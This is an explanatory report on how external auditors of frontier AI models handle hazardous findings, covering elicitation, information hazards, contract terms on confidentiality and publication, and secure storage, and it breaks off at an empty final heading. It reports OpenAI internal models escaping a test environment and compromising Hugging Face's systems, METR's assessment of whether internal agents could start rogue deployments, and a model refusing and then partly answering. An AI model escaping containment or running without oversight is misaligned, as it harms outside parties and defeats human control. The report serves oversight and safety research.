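# Handling hazardous findings from external audits of AI models

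## What is a hazardous finding, and how does an audit produce one?

An external audit of an AI model is an assessment of the model, or of the company that trains it (the developer), by an outside organisation (the auditor). Many sources call the auditor an evaluator, assessor or tester. Some auditors are non-profit groups, such as METR, which studies the risks of AI systems that act on their own, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Others are public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Much of their work is testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether the developer's safeguards would prevent it.

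A hazardous finding is an audit result whose details could help someone cause serious harm if they spread. For example, an auditor who tests whether a model can write working instructions for a weapon, and finds that it can, now has a copy of those instructions.

### Forms of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reserves the word "auditing" for verification based on deep access to a developer's non-public information. By that standard, most outside assessments are not audits, since they rely on public information and products anyone can use. A wider definition is more useful for hazardous findings, because a tester with an ordinary account can find one too.

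Auditors usually work remotely, sending questions or tasks to the model through an interface and studying its responses. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. Grey-box access also lets the auditor see some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access lets the auditor see all of them and retrain the model. SecureBio ran a remote test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Its staff gave the model written biology tests and design tasks that required software tools, and three biologists with doctorates spent about 22 hours in conversation with it. GPT-5.5 was then a non-public model, meaning a model, version or snapshot that the developer has not released to the general public. Auditors' access can extend to a developer's most capable internal models, as in the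 work that METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Released models refuse many harmful requests, partly because developers train them to and partly because separate filters block certain questions and answers. A helpful-only model is a version that the developer trains to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that testers can measure what it can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how a panel of specialists used one to test biological scenarios they had devised, before the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They scored how much the model's guidance would help experts like themselves and how much it would help novices.

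In an embedded assessment, outsiders work with employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and a second group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. The hazardous material in such an audit is more likely to be a description of the developer's defences than a recipe, and the auditor may learn some of it by accident, for instance by overhearing a conversation. However, the developer can require auditors to use its laptops and work in locked rooms, which it cannot do in a remote test.

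An audit can give outsiders hazardous material even if they only review documents and never test the model themselves. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that outsiders can download and modify, it retrained the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. The company asked external assessors to review this method, and they received records of the tests and details of the retraining.

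### Why auditors draw out dangerous outputs

Elicitation is the effort to make a model show the most it can do in a given area, which can mean drawing out dangerous answers it would otherwise decline to give. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of whether its safeguards hold. Tests of the first kind use elicitation because a refusal is evidence that the safeguards work but hardly evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

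OpenAI let the organisations testing biology and cybersecurity try its models both with and without safeguards. The unprotected version shows a model's underlying ability. Comparing that with how much of it an ordinary user can reach in the protected version gives a rough measure of what the safeguards contribute.

A model's underlying ability matters because safeguards fail. After two years of testing, AISI had found every system it examined vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in public use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological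 tests, therefore counts it as selective disclosure when a developer publishes only the results of the safeguarded model, because they make the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. Safeguards can also make that ability hard to measure. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI had switched off the biological content filter, but the model still had its trained refusals, and it refused so often on one set of protein-design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions.

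To some extent, auditors already use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions on practical laboratory work but leaves out overtly hazardous material, so it produces a score rather than dangerous instructions. GPT-5.5 scored 52%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test, though experts often answer only a subset of the questions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that reviewers have to judge whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or only a good grasp of microbiology. Tests that are closer to the real task provide better evidence, but their transcripts are more dangerous.

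An auditor's method for eliciting a dangerous output can be as sensitive as the output itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats research on assessing dangerous abilities as partly in rivals' mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more of those abilities could be sensitive to share. A malicious auditor is another risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that such an evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack.

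### Five kinds of finding

Hazardous findings come in five kinds, and a single test can produce several of them at once.

- Dangerous content is text, code or a design that would itself help an attacker, such as the step-level help that OpenAI's specialists looked for in their biological scenarios.
- Proof of a dangerous ability is evidence that a model can do something harmful, such as AISI's result, covered in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, that AI makes non-experts almost five times likelier than the internet alone does to write a feasible protocol for one hazardous kind of virology work.
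- A weakness in a safeguard is a gap in the developer's protections: SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 refuse some tasks and then supply part of the answer anyway.
- A flaw in someone else's software is one that a model finds in systems its developer does not own, such as the weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026. (Their own researchers found these while testing unreleased models; no external auditor was involved.)
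- Harm done to outsiders by the test itself is damage to people who never agreed to take part, as when OpenAI's internal models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

The possible responses to a finding depend heavily on its kind. The developer can repair its own safeguards, but a flaw in someone else's software has to be repaired by that software's owner. Dangerous content can't be repaired, so the only option is to lock up or delete the copies. A dangerous ability stays in the model unless the developer retrains the model, so developers usually add more safeguards around it. Some safeguard weaknesses are also transferable flaws, meaning that they affect other developers' models too, so their discovery concerns companies that had no part in the audit.

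### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the information must be true, the definition excludes a model's plausible but wrong recipe but covers an expert's notes on which of the model's answers are right, so careful grading can make an audit's records more dangerous than the raw transcripts.

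Bostrom sorted these hazards by the way the information travels. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs even without the specifics. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to facts that are already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and pointing out the most potent ones shortens an attacker's search. Bostrom's other three modes are less relevant to audits: examples that others imitate, acts that reveal something about the sender, and presentations so vivid that they provoke dangerous states of mind.

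Bostrom's second classification, by effect, includes the loss of a firm's intellectual property to a rival. In his terms, a developer that wants trade secrets removed from an audit report and an auditor that wants a recipe removed are both guarding against an information hazard. Only the recipe is a hazardous finding as this report uses the term, but the two motives are easy to confuse when both lead to redactions.

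A finding can be hazardous even when the method behind it is withheld. Bostrom argued that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to replicate it. Anyone deciding whether to attempt a hard project has to weigh the chance that it cannot be done, and a demonstration removes that doubt. In the cryptography announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and even the exact timelines of discovery, presumably because the time a discovery took is a clue to its difficulty. Readers still learned that the weaknesses exist, that they lie in the underlying mathematics, and that researchers came upon them while testing AI models. A rival team with a comparable model now knows that the search can succeed. The news itself also had effects. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption rattled markets.

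Withholding the fact would also have had a drawback, since defenders need it in order to act. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the secret is valuable.

How much the bare fact of a finding adds depends on what people already believe. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* openly described two AI-assisted attacks on cryptographic algorithms, neither of which affected any system in production. SecureBio announced that GPT-5.5 had outperformed all its virology experts, but a Google model had already done so, and a would-be attacker could learn little from the announcement. How much the fact adds also depends on who can fill in the missing details. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute reported on a test of whether AI coding agents can rebuild published biological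 AI tools from limited information. To the extent that they can, withholding the details protects less than it used to.

Bostrom catalogued the hazards but expressly left aside how common they are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. His categories help an auditor identify what makes a finding dangerous, but not decide whether to publish it.

### The life of a finding

Handling a finding well takes six steps: elicitation, triage, containment, notification, fixing and publication. The sequence resembles coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of reporting a software flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or a deadline. Biologists face a similar problem with dual-use research of concern, life-science research whose results could readily be misapplied to cause serious harm.

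Elicitation usually involves only the auditor and the developer. The developer has given the auditor access to a dangerous version of its product and worries about leaks. The auditor worries about being sued for the testing and may ask for a safe harbour, which is the developer's promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing within agreed limits.

Triage means deciding whether the result is real, how serious it is and who could exploit it. SecureBio decides whether material is too hazardous to release by comparing it with a set of prompts that it thinks models should refuse, or by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments. The developer has a stake in the decision because it can delay a launch. Outside specialists also take part, although each consultation increases the number of people who know about the finding.

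Containment limits the number of people who know about a hazardous finding. The auditor and the developer may agree on an embargo, a period during which everyone who knows about the finding keeps it private. They may also use tiered access, which gives readers different levels of detail according to need and vetting. Members of the public have the most to lose from a leak, and at this stage they do not know that the finding exists.

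The next step is notification. The developer normally learns of the finding first. A government, the owner of flawed software, the victims of a test that went wrong, or other developers with the same weakness may be notified after that. Notifying these parties is different from making the finding public. The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, and until its first public trends report it shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. If the first recipient does nothing, the auditor may escalate the finding to someone with more authority, such as the developer's board.

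Whoever controls the faulty system has to fix it, and its users bear the risk in the meantime. Some faults have no patch, and sometimes a finding has to be published before the fix. The cryptographic weaknesses have always existed in the mathematics, so the remedy is to move to newer standards built on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but they disclosed the weaknesses publicly long before then because nobody can ask the whole internet to migrate in private.

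Researchers, customers, investors and voters who read a published report want enough detail to judge its conclusions for themselves. The standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose would have reports include a sample test question and the model's response, either of which may contain hazardous information. They propose redaction, the removal of details from a report before others see it, combined with a statement from an independent body that has seen the full version. In its GPT-5.5 report, SecureBio printed one of the model's refusals but replaced the dual-use goal and the names of suitable tools with bracketed descriptions. Its rules also require a materiality statement, in which the auditor says whether redactions affect what readers can conclude. Brundage and colleagues would send the unredacted report to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators. An auditor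 working under contract may need the developer's approval before it publishes anything.

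## Who owns a finding and controls its use?

The contract between an auditor and a developer mostly determines whether the auditor needs the developer's approval to publish, and few of these contracts are public. Ownership of a finding covers four separate rights, which different parties can hold.

### Four rights

Title is ownership of the things an auditor produces, such as its report, transcripts, code and test questions. A contract can leave title with the auditor or transfer it to the developer. Nobody can hold title to a fact, such as a model's ability to write working instructions for a weapon, although the auditor's description of that ability may be someone's property.

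The duty of confidence is a promise not to reveal certain information. It matters more than ownership because it can cover facts as well as documents. An auditor that owns its report may still have no right to show it to anyone.

The right to publish is separate again, because a contract can require approval for every publication, including one that contains nothing confidential.

The right to use a finding is permission to act on it, for example by doing further research, designing a new test or repairing the fault. Restrictions on use can hinder repairs. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave partner organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, which they used to look for software flaws. Their agreements included confidentiality terms, which an Anthropic spokesperson said the partners had requested. But a flaw that one partner finds may affect many organisations outside the project,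 and they can't protect themselves if nobody tells them about it. In May 2026, Gizmodo reported that the agreements had since changed so that partners could share key information more broadly.

### OpenAI's contract clauses

In November 2025, OpenAI published three excerpts from its agreements with outside organisations that test its models before release. It called them illustrative, so a particular auditor's terms may differ.

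The publication clause leaves the question of title open. Either the auditor (the "Supplier") keeps the right to use its work product for research, or OpenAI "licenses back" that right, which implies that OpenAI owns the work under some agreements. The auditor ends up with the same permission in both cases. It may use its work for research, academic publication, science and education, on three conditions:

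- the use is not commercial;
- it does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information, unless OpenAI has agreed in writing beforehand;
- the auditor submits it to OpenAI and gets written approval before any publication or disclosure.

The approval condition applies even if the auditor has already removed everything confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not limit it to those grounds or set a deadline for a reply. OpenAI has approved detailed reports under this policy, including METR's on GPT-5 and one on its o1 model by Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers. This is some evidence that auditors can get approval, but outsiders don't know how many reports OpenAI has refused or what it asked auditors to change.

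The same clause counts three things as confidential: non-public models, their outputs, and any work product the auditor created or discovered by using them. This covers test scores and the plain statement that the model can do something dangerous, as well as dangerous text such as a transcript containing a recipe.

Whether a model is non-public depends on its status on the date the auditor proposes to publish, not the date of the test. This usually helps the auditor, because its findings no longer meet this definition once OpenAI releases the model. But the definition also covers individual versions and snapshots (copies of a model saved at particular points in its development), many of which are never released to the public.

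The confidentiality clause is broader still. It covers all of the auditor's work product, with no exception for work on released models, and information about OpenAI's business and technology that the auditor obtains during the work. It also covers the terms of the agreement itself, so the auditor needs OpenAI's permission to tell readers what restrictions it accepted.

The auditor may use confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI. Read literally, this would forbid the research that the publication clause allows. If both clauses are in the same contract, the specific permission presumably overrides the general ban. Even then, an auditor that suspects a weakness in OpenAI's safeguards also affects a rival's model could perhaps test that suspicion as research, but it could not warn the rival without OpenAI's written permission.

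### The exceptions

The confidentiality clause has three exceptions. The auditor may share information that is already public through no fault of its own, information it can show it rightfully had before, and information it rightfully receives from someone else who is free to share it. These exceptions are common in non-disclosure agreements. They cover test questions that an auditor wrote before the contract began, but they rarely help with a new finding, because nobody had it before.

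OpenAI's third excerpt is a longer list of exceptions, and four of them matter for hazardous findings.

The duty of confidence ends two years after the information is disclosed, but the auditor must protect trade secrets for as long as they remain trade secrets. In US law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

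A researcher may include information in a non-commercial research or academic publication if OpenAI has approved it in writing or if the information comes from a version of the technology that OpenAI has made generally available.

**Independent development.** The duty does not cover information that the auditor's staff developed without using OpenAI's proprietary material, provided those staff never had access to it. An auditor could in principle keep two teams, one working under the agreement and one outside it.

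The auditor may disclose what a law or court order requires. It must try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment or a protective order, and allow OpenAI to take part in the proceeding. This exception does not protect an auditor who reports a worrying result to a regulator when no law requires the report.

The excerpts seem to come from more than one agreement. The publication and confidentiality clauses refer to a "Supplier" who performs services, while the list of exceptions refers to a "Receiving Party", a "Researcher" and "Proprietary Information". OpenAI may use one contract for testing firms and another for academic researchers. If so, a testing firm's contract may not include the two-year limit.

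### A worked example

Suppose an auditor tests a model snapshot for OpenAI in January 2026 and gets it to produce usable instructions for a dangerous experiment. OpenAI decides not to release that snapshot, and in March it releases a later version with stronger safeguards. When may the auditor publish the finding?

The auditor can publish at any time with OpenAI's written permission. Without it, the publication clause keeps the finding confidential indefinitely, even after the March release, because the snapshot itself is still a non-public model. The auditor can't publish the instructions or tell anyone that the snapshot produced them.

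The auditor could repeat its test on the March model. OpenAI's evaluators may publish without approval if they independently test a deployed model, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices. But the finding would be about a different model from the snapshot. If the new safeguards work, the auditor can report only that the released model refuses, and the public never learns what the snapshot could do.

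If the auditor's agreement includes the two-year limit, the duty of confidence could end in January 2028. The two years run from disclosure, and it is not obvious when OpenAI "disclosed" a text that the auditor itself elicited, although the natural reading seems to be the day the model produced it. OpenAI could also argue that the finding is a trade secret. A recipe for a dangerous experiment has no obvious commercial value to an AI company, but knowledge of what its unreleased models can do might have some. Even if the duty of confidence lapses, the auditor may still need approval to publish, which is a separate requirement.

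A court could order disclosure sooner, but OpenAI could ask for a protective order, so a judge might see the finding without it becoming public.

None of these answers depends on how dangerous the finding is. The clauses protect OpenAI's information, which includes both the instructions and the fact that a model produced them. Publishing the instructions is hardly ever justified, but governments and other developers may need to know, for safety, that an unreleased model has reached this level. The clauses can suppress that fact indefinitely. They could also stop protecting the instructions after two years, and then only the auditor's own policy or some law outside the contract would keep them private.

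### METR's terms in 2026

Other arrangements give the auditor more control. In July 2025, a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies which publication terms they had used, and the options included:

- the auditor publishes without approval once the model is released;
- the auditor publishes after the company has reviewed the text and perhaps redacted it;
- the company commits in advance to print the auditor's own report, without redactions, in the document it issues with the model.

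METR negotiated different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report assesses whether AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. OpenAI's 2025 clauses would have made much of the report confidential because it relied partly on unreleased models.

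METR first wrote a private report for each company. After each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve. METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluation reports for review and approval.

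The companies therefore decided which of their facts appeared in the report, but METR reached its own conclusions. It could publish its judgement that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. In the example of the unreleased snapshot, a company could have kept the instructions out of the report, but METR could still have considered them in its overall risk assessment.

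METR itself described weaknesses in the terms. Any company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn without readers ever knowing that it took part, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company did so. The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only if it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies removed some interesting supporting details without any explicit note.

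METR's need for good relations with the companies also affected what it published. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided drawing attention to comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. An auditor with a full right to publish may therefore still hold back because it wants the company to invite it again.

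### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be free to publish their main conclusions "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the discussions. According to Stan's (2026) summary of the Reuters report, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

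The companies worried mainly about trade secrets, not dangerous content. They feared that staff from an embedded assessment could take proprietary information to a rival. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For instance, a description of how a model was trained could be both a trade secret and relevant to its risk.

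Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. Evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. Firms new to its models must submit their reports to Anthropic for review and approval during an initial learning period.

There is a reasonable case for some review, since a newcomer may misread a result and publish a false alarm. But a company can correct mistakes by commenting on a draft, as the four companies did with METR's, without having the power to approve it. It is also unclear how long the learning period lasts. New auditors probably have the least bargaining power, so a sign-off rule falls on the firms least able to resist it.

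OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. This power is narrower than the one it described in November 2025, when it said it reviewed and approved assessors' publications.

A developer's comments can influence an auditor's report even if the developer has no veto. After METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). They also stated that, apart from exclusions they had marked, the report omitted nothing relevant to their conclusions. Some of the changes may have been improvements, but readers can't tell without seeing the earlier draft.

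Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that METR staff had begun working with employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. But Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company keeps some safety information private because it could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, like details of computing power or training. Readers of a redacted report can't tell which reason applied unless the auditor explains it.

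### The November 2026 pilots

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are more detailed. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced work with four organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and the non-profit research lab Transluce. The protocols cover dispute resolution, conversations with employees, and periods for publication and responsible disclosure.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce has editorial control over its report but may not publish results related to internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. All the information in the public report will come from assessments of released models. If Transluce elicits something dangerous from a model that OpenAI never releases, it may not publish that result.

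Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disagreements over redactions to OpenAI's executives and to that committee. This improves on the 2025 clauses, which as published name no recipient other than OpenAI. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation rather than an outside authority, and it has no obvious reason to tell a rival about a flaw that might also affect the rival's models.

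For released models, OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly whether these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will also report what access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined.

Apollo Research accepted somewhat different limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". The 2025 publication clause did not contain this restriction. The restriction may be hard to enforce, since a company that dislikes a finding can usually identify something confidential in the evidence for it.

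Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a safeguard was switched off for a month, Apollo has to find the records or ask the company to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the agreement. The 2025 confidentiality clause kept even the terms secret.

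### Government testers

Government bodies test models under separate agreements, about which much less is known. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to major new models before and after their release, joint research, and feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements, in collaboration with the institute's British counterpart. The announcement does not mention who owns the results, who may publish them or which other agencies may see them.

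In August 2026, leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the US government review frontier models, but the administration does not plan to publish it (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether either a company or the government can stop the other from disclosing a finding. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that prominent organisations from both left and right have asked for the text.

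These rights matter more for a government than for a non-profit, because a government can do more with a finding. It can warn the operators of power grids and hospitals, but an intelligence agency could also keep a software flaw for its own use. It also matters who inside the government sees the results. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US testing body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

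Government testers are not guaranteed access to models. In September 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute. Where testing is voluntary, a government tester has some of the same reasons as METR to stay on good terms with the companies.

### Auditors without a contract

By default, an auditor that tests a released model without any contract owns what it writes, owes the developer no duty of confidence, can publish when it likes, and can pass its findings to anyone who might fix the problem.

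METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers and three with no company involvement. Those three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), two Chinese companies that let anyone download many of their models. METR accepts no payment for any of this work, so the two kinds of report differ in access and obligations rather than in payment.

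A tester who downloads a model can run it privately, but one who uses a company's online service has usually accepted terms of use. Those terms may prohibit attempts to get around safeguards unless the developer offers a safe harbour. Neither tester can see unreleased snapshots, helpful-only versions or internal records unless the developer shares them, so they can infer little about the model's underlying ability from a refusal.

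Working without a contract also makes an auditor's hazardous findings harder to contain. If the auditor elicits a working recipe from a public model, the developer has no agreed right to see the report before publication or to ask for redactions. Whether the recipe stays private depends on the auditor's own rules and on general law.

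## How are dangerous details kept out of the wrong hands?

An auditor has the most control over a dangerous detail before the model produces it. Once the model has written out a harmful procedure, copies can end up in the auditor's logs, the developer's logs, a reviewer's notes and a draft report, and somebody has to protect all of them.

### Limiting what a test creates

A proxy task is a harmless exercise that needs much the same skills as a dangerous one. An auditor can test whether a model can fix a failed laboratory procedure by asking about a harmless bacterium instead of a pathogen. To test hacking skills, it can build a practice network with planted flaws, so that a successful attack reveals nothing about anyone's real software.

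It is hard to know how far a result on a proxy task carries over to the real one. Textbooks cover harmless bacteria thoroughly, so a model might do well on the proxy and badly on the real task. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of the federal industry department ISED, advises evaluators to give readers enough detail to judge whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture. The institute also accepts that effective tests of weapons knowledge may need detailed questions and answers about making weapons.

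When testers must use the real task, they can ask the model for only part of it. To show that a safeguard has failed, they may only need to see the model start to comply, and they can cap the length of its answers. To measure ability, they can test the steps of a procedure in separate sessions so that no log contains the whole sequence. But this doesn't test whether the model can help put the steps together, which may be the hardest part for a novice. Software can score each answer and keep only the score, but then nobody can check the scoring later. ISED recommends human spot checks because a model acting as judge can make systematic mistakes, such as miscounting refusals.

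A stopping rule is a condition, written down before the test, that tells testers when to stop. It may depend on severity, so that testers end the session and call a senior colleague if the model produces anything on an agreed list. It may also depend on whether the auditor already has its answer. In an example from ISED's guidance, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, is 74% to 89%. With 21 correct answers out of only 25, the interval would be about 65% to 94%, which is wide but still shows that the model gets more than half of such questions right. If the auditor needed to know only that, the other 75 questions would produce dangerous answers unnecessarily. But even 100 questions would be too few to show whether the model beats an older one that scored 80%, and halving the width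 of the interval takes about four times as many questions.

The auditor has to fix the number of questions in advance or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks. An auditor who checks the result after every answer and stops as soon as it seems clear will be wrong too often.

Stopping early is easiest to justify after a positive result, because one clear demonstration can settle whether a model is able to do something. A negative result takes more effort to establish, since weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, but a model that keeps failing also produces less dangerous material. Cases where the model gets things partly right and the testers improve their methods until it succeeds are harder to handle, because the testers then have to protect both a dangerous output and a sensitive method.

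### Storing transcripts and access keys

In an account of its own security, METR (2026) sorts the data it handles into four categories, from least to most sensitive:

- published results and transcripts;
- unpublished results and outputs from public models, and the access keys to those models;
- results and outputs from private models, or outputs that include a model's hidden reasoning, and the keys to non-public models and models without their usual safeguards;
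- companies' most sensitive information, such as model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

METR uses internal barriers so that only some staff can access private-model data and sensitive company information. It applies lighter controls to work on public models to avoid slowing its researchers down.

This order mostly follows how secret the material is to a company rather than how dangerous it would be to the public. Read literally, it would put a working weapon recipe from a public model in the second category, below a harmless transcript from an unreleased one. METR describes the scheme as simplified, and its work on autonomous AI agents probably yields few weapon recipes. An auditor of biological or chemical risks would also need to grade its files by hazard.

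The access keys should have at least as much protection as the transcripts. An access key is a code that lets a program use a model, much like a password. Someone who steals the key to a helpful-only model can ask for as many dangerous answers as they like until someone cancels the key, whereas a stolen transcript gives them only one.

Zero data retention is one of several practices that reduce the number of copies of dangerous details. Under this arrangement, the developer's service does not keep prompts and answers after processing them. This protects the auditor's test questions, which the developer could otherwise read or train on. It also leaves the auditor with the only copy of a dangerous answer. However, if someone steals the auditor's access key, the developer has no record of what the thief asked.

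In an embedded assessment, the developer can keep all sensitive material on its own equipment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al.) suggests limiting what evaluators take offsite, supervising their activity and separating them physically from unrelated operations. The paper proposes these measures mainly to protect intellectual property, but they can also contain dangerous details. The drawback is that the developer then holds the evidence against itself, and an auditor without its own notes can't easily defend a finding that the developer later disputes.

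Deleting the notes after the audit removes the risk of a leak, but it also prevents anyone from checking the work. An alternative is escrow, in which an independent party holds an encrypted copy and releases it only under agreed conditions, such as a dispute or a court order. The parties can divide the decryption key so that none of them can open the file alone. Escrow adds another target for thieves, so it makes most sense for a few transcripts that support an important conclusion. For the rest, the auditor can keep the scores and a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long transcript from its hash, but if the developer still has the file, the hash can show whether anyone has altered it.

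### METR's two security incidents

Auditors hold keys and data from several developers, which makes them attractive targets. METR had two notable incidents in the first half of 2026. It considers both near-misses and believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either.

In March, an attacker stole a key that METR used to access public models. A researcher who had no access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. AI had written most of the application, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login check, so anyone on the internet could reach the application for several days. The attacker got the key from one of the agents and used it for three weeks, spending about $600,000 in credits.

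METR was slow to notice for fairly mundane reasons. Its evaluations normally use huge volumes of model output, and its staff had grown used to strange error messages while testing unreleased models. The developer had also provided the credits for free, so METR received no bill, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key.

This key gave access only to models that anyone can pay to use. METR guards its keys to unprotected models more closely, so the incident doesn't show that a thief could have used one of those for three weeks. But audits typically involve generous free access and unusual patterns of use, which both make theft harder to spot.

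In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses in METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their credentials. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query a database behind its public transcript viewer. The database was supposed to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but some outputs from sensitive ones had ended up in it.

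An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it, and METR took the service offline and paid a reward. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw. METR's barriers between categories of data failed because they worked only for files stored in the right place. An auditor can avoid the risk of misfiling a dangerous transcript by deleting it or never creating it.

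METR responded by separating its public applications from its internal systems, adding alerts for unusual use of keys, tightening its rules against putting METR data on outside devices, and hiring a security lead. This account is METR's own, although an outside security firm validated its findings on the March theft. METR showed a draft to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes. Few auditors have published anything comparable, and smaller ones may not have the staff to notice such an attack.

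### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

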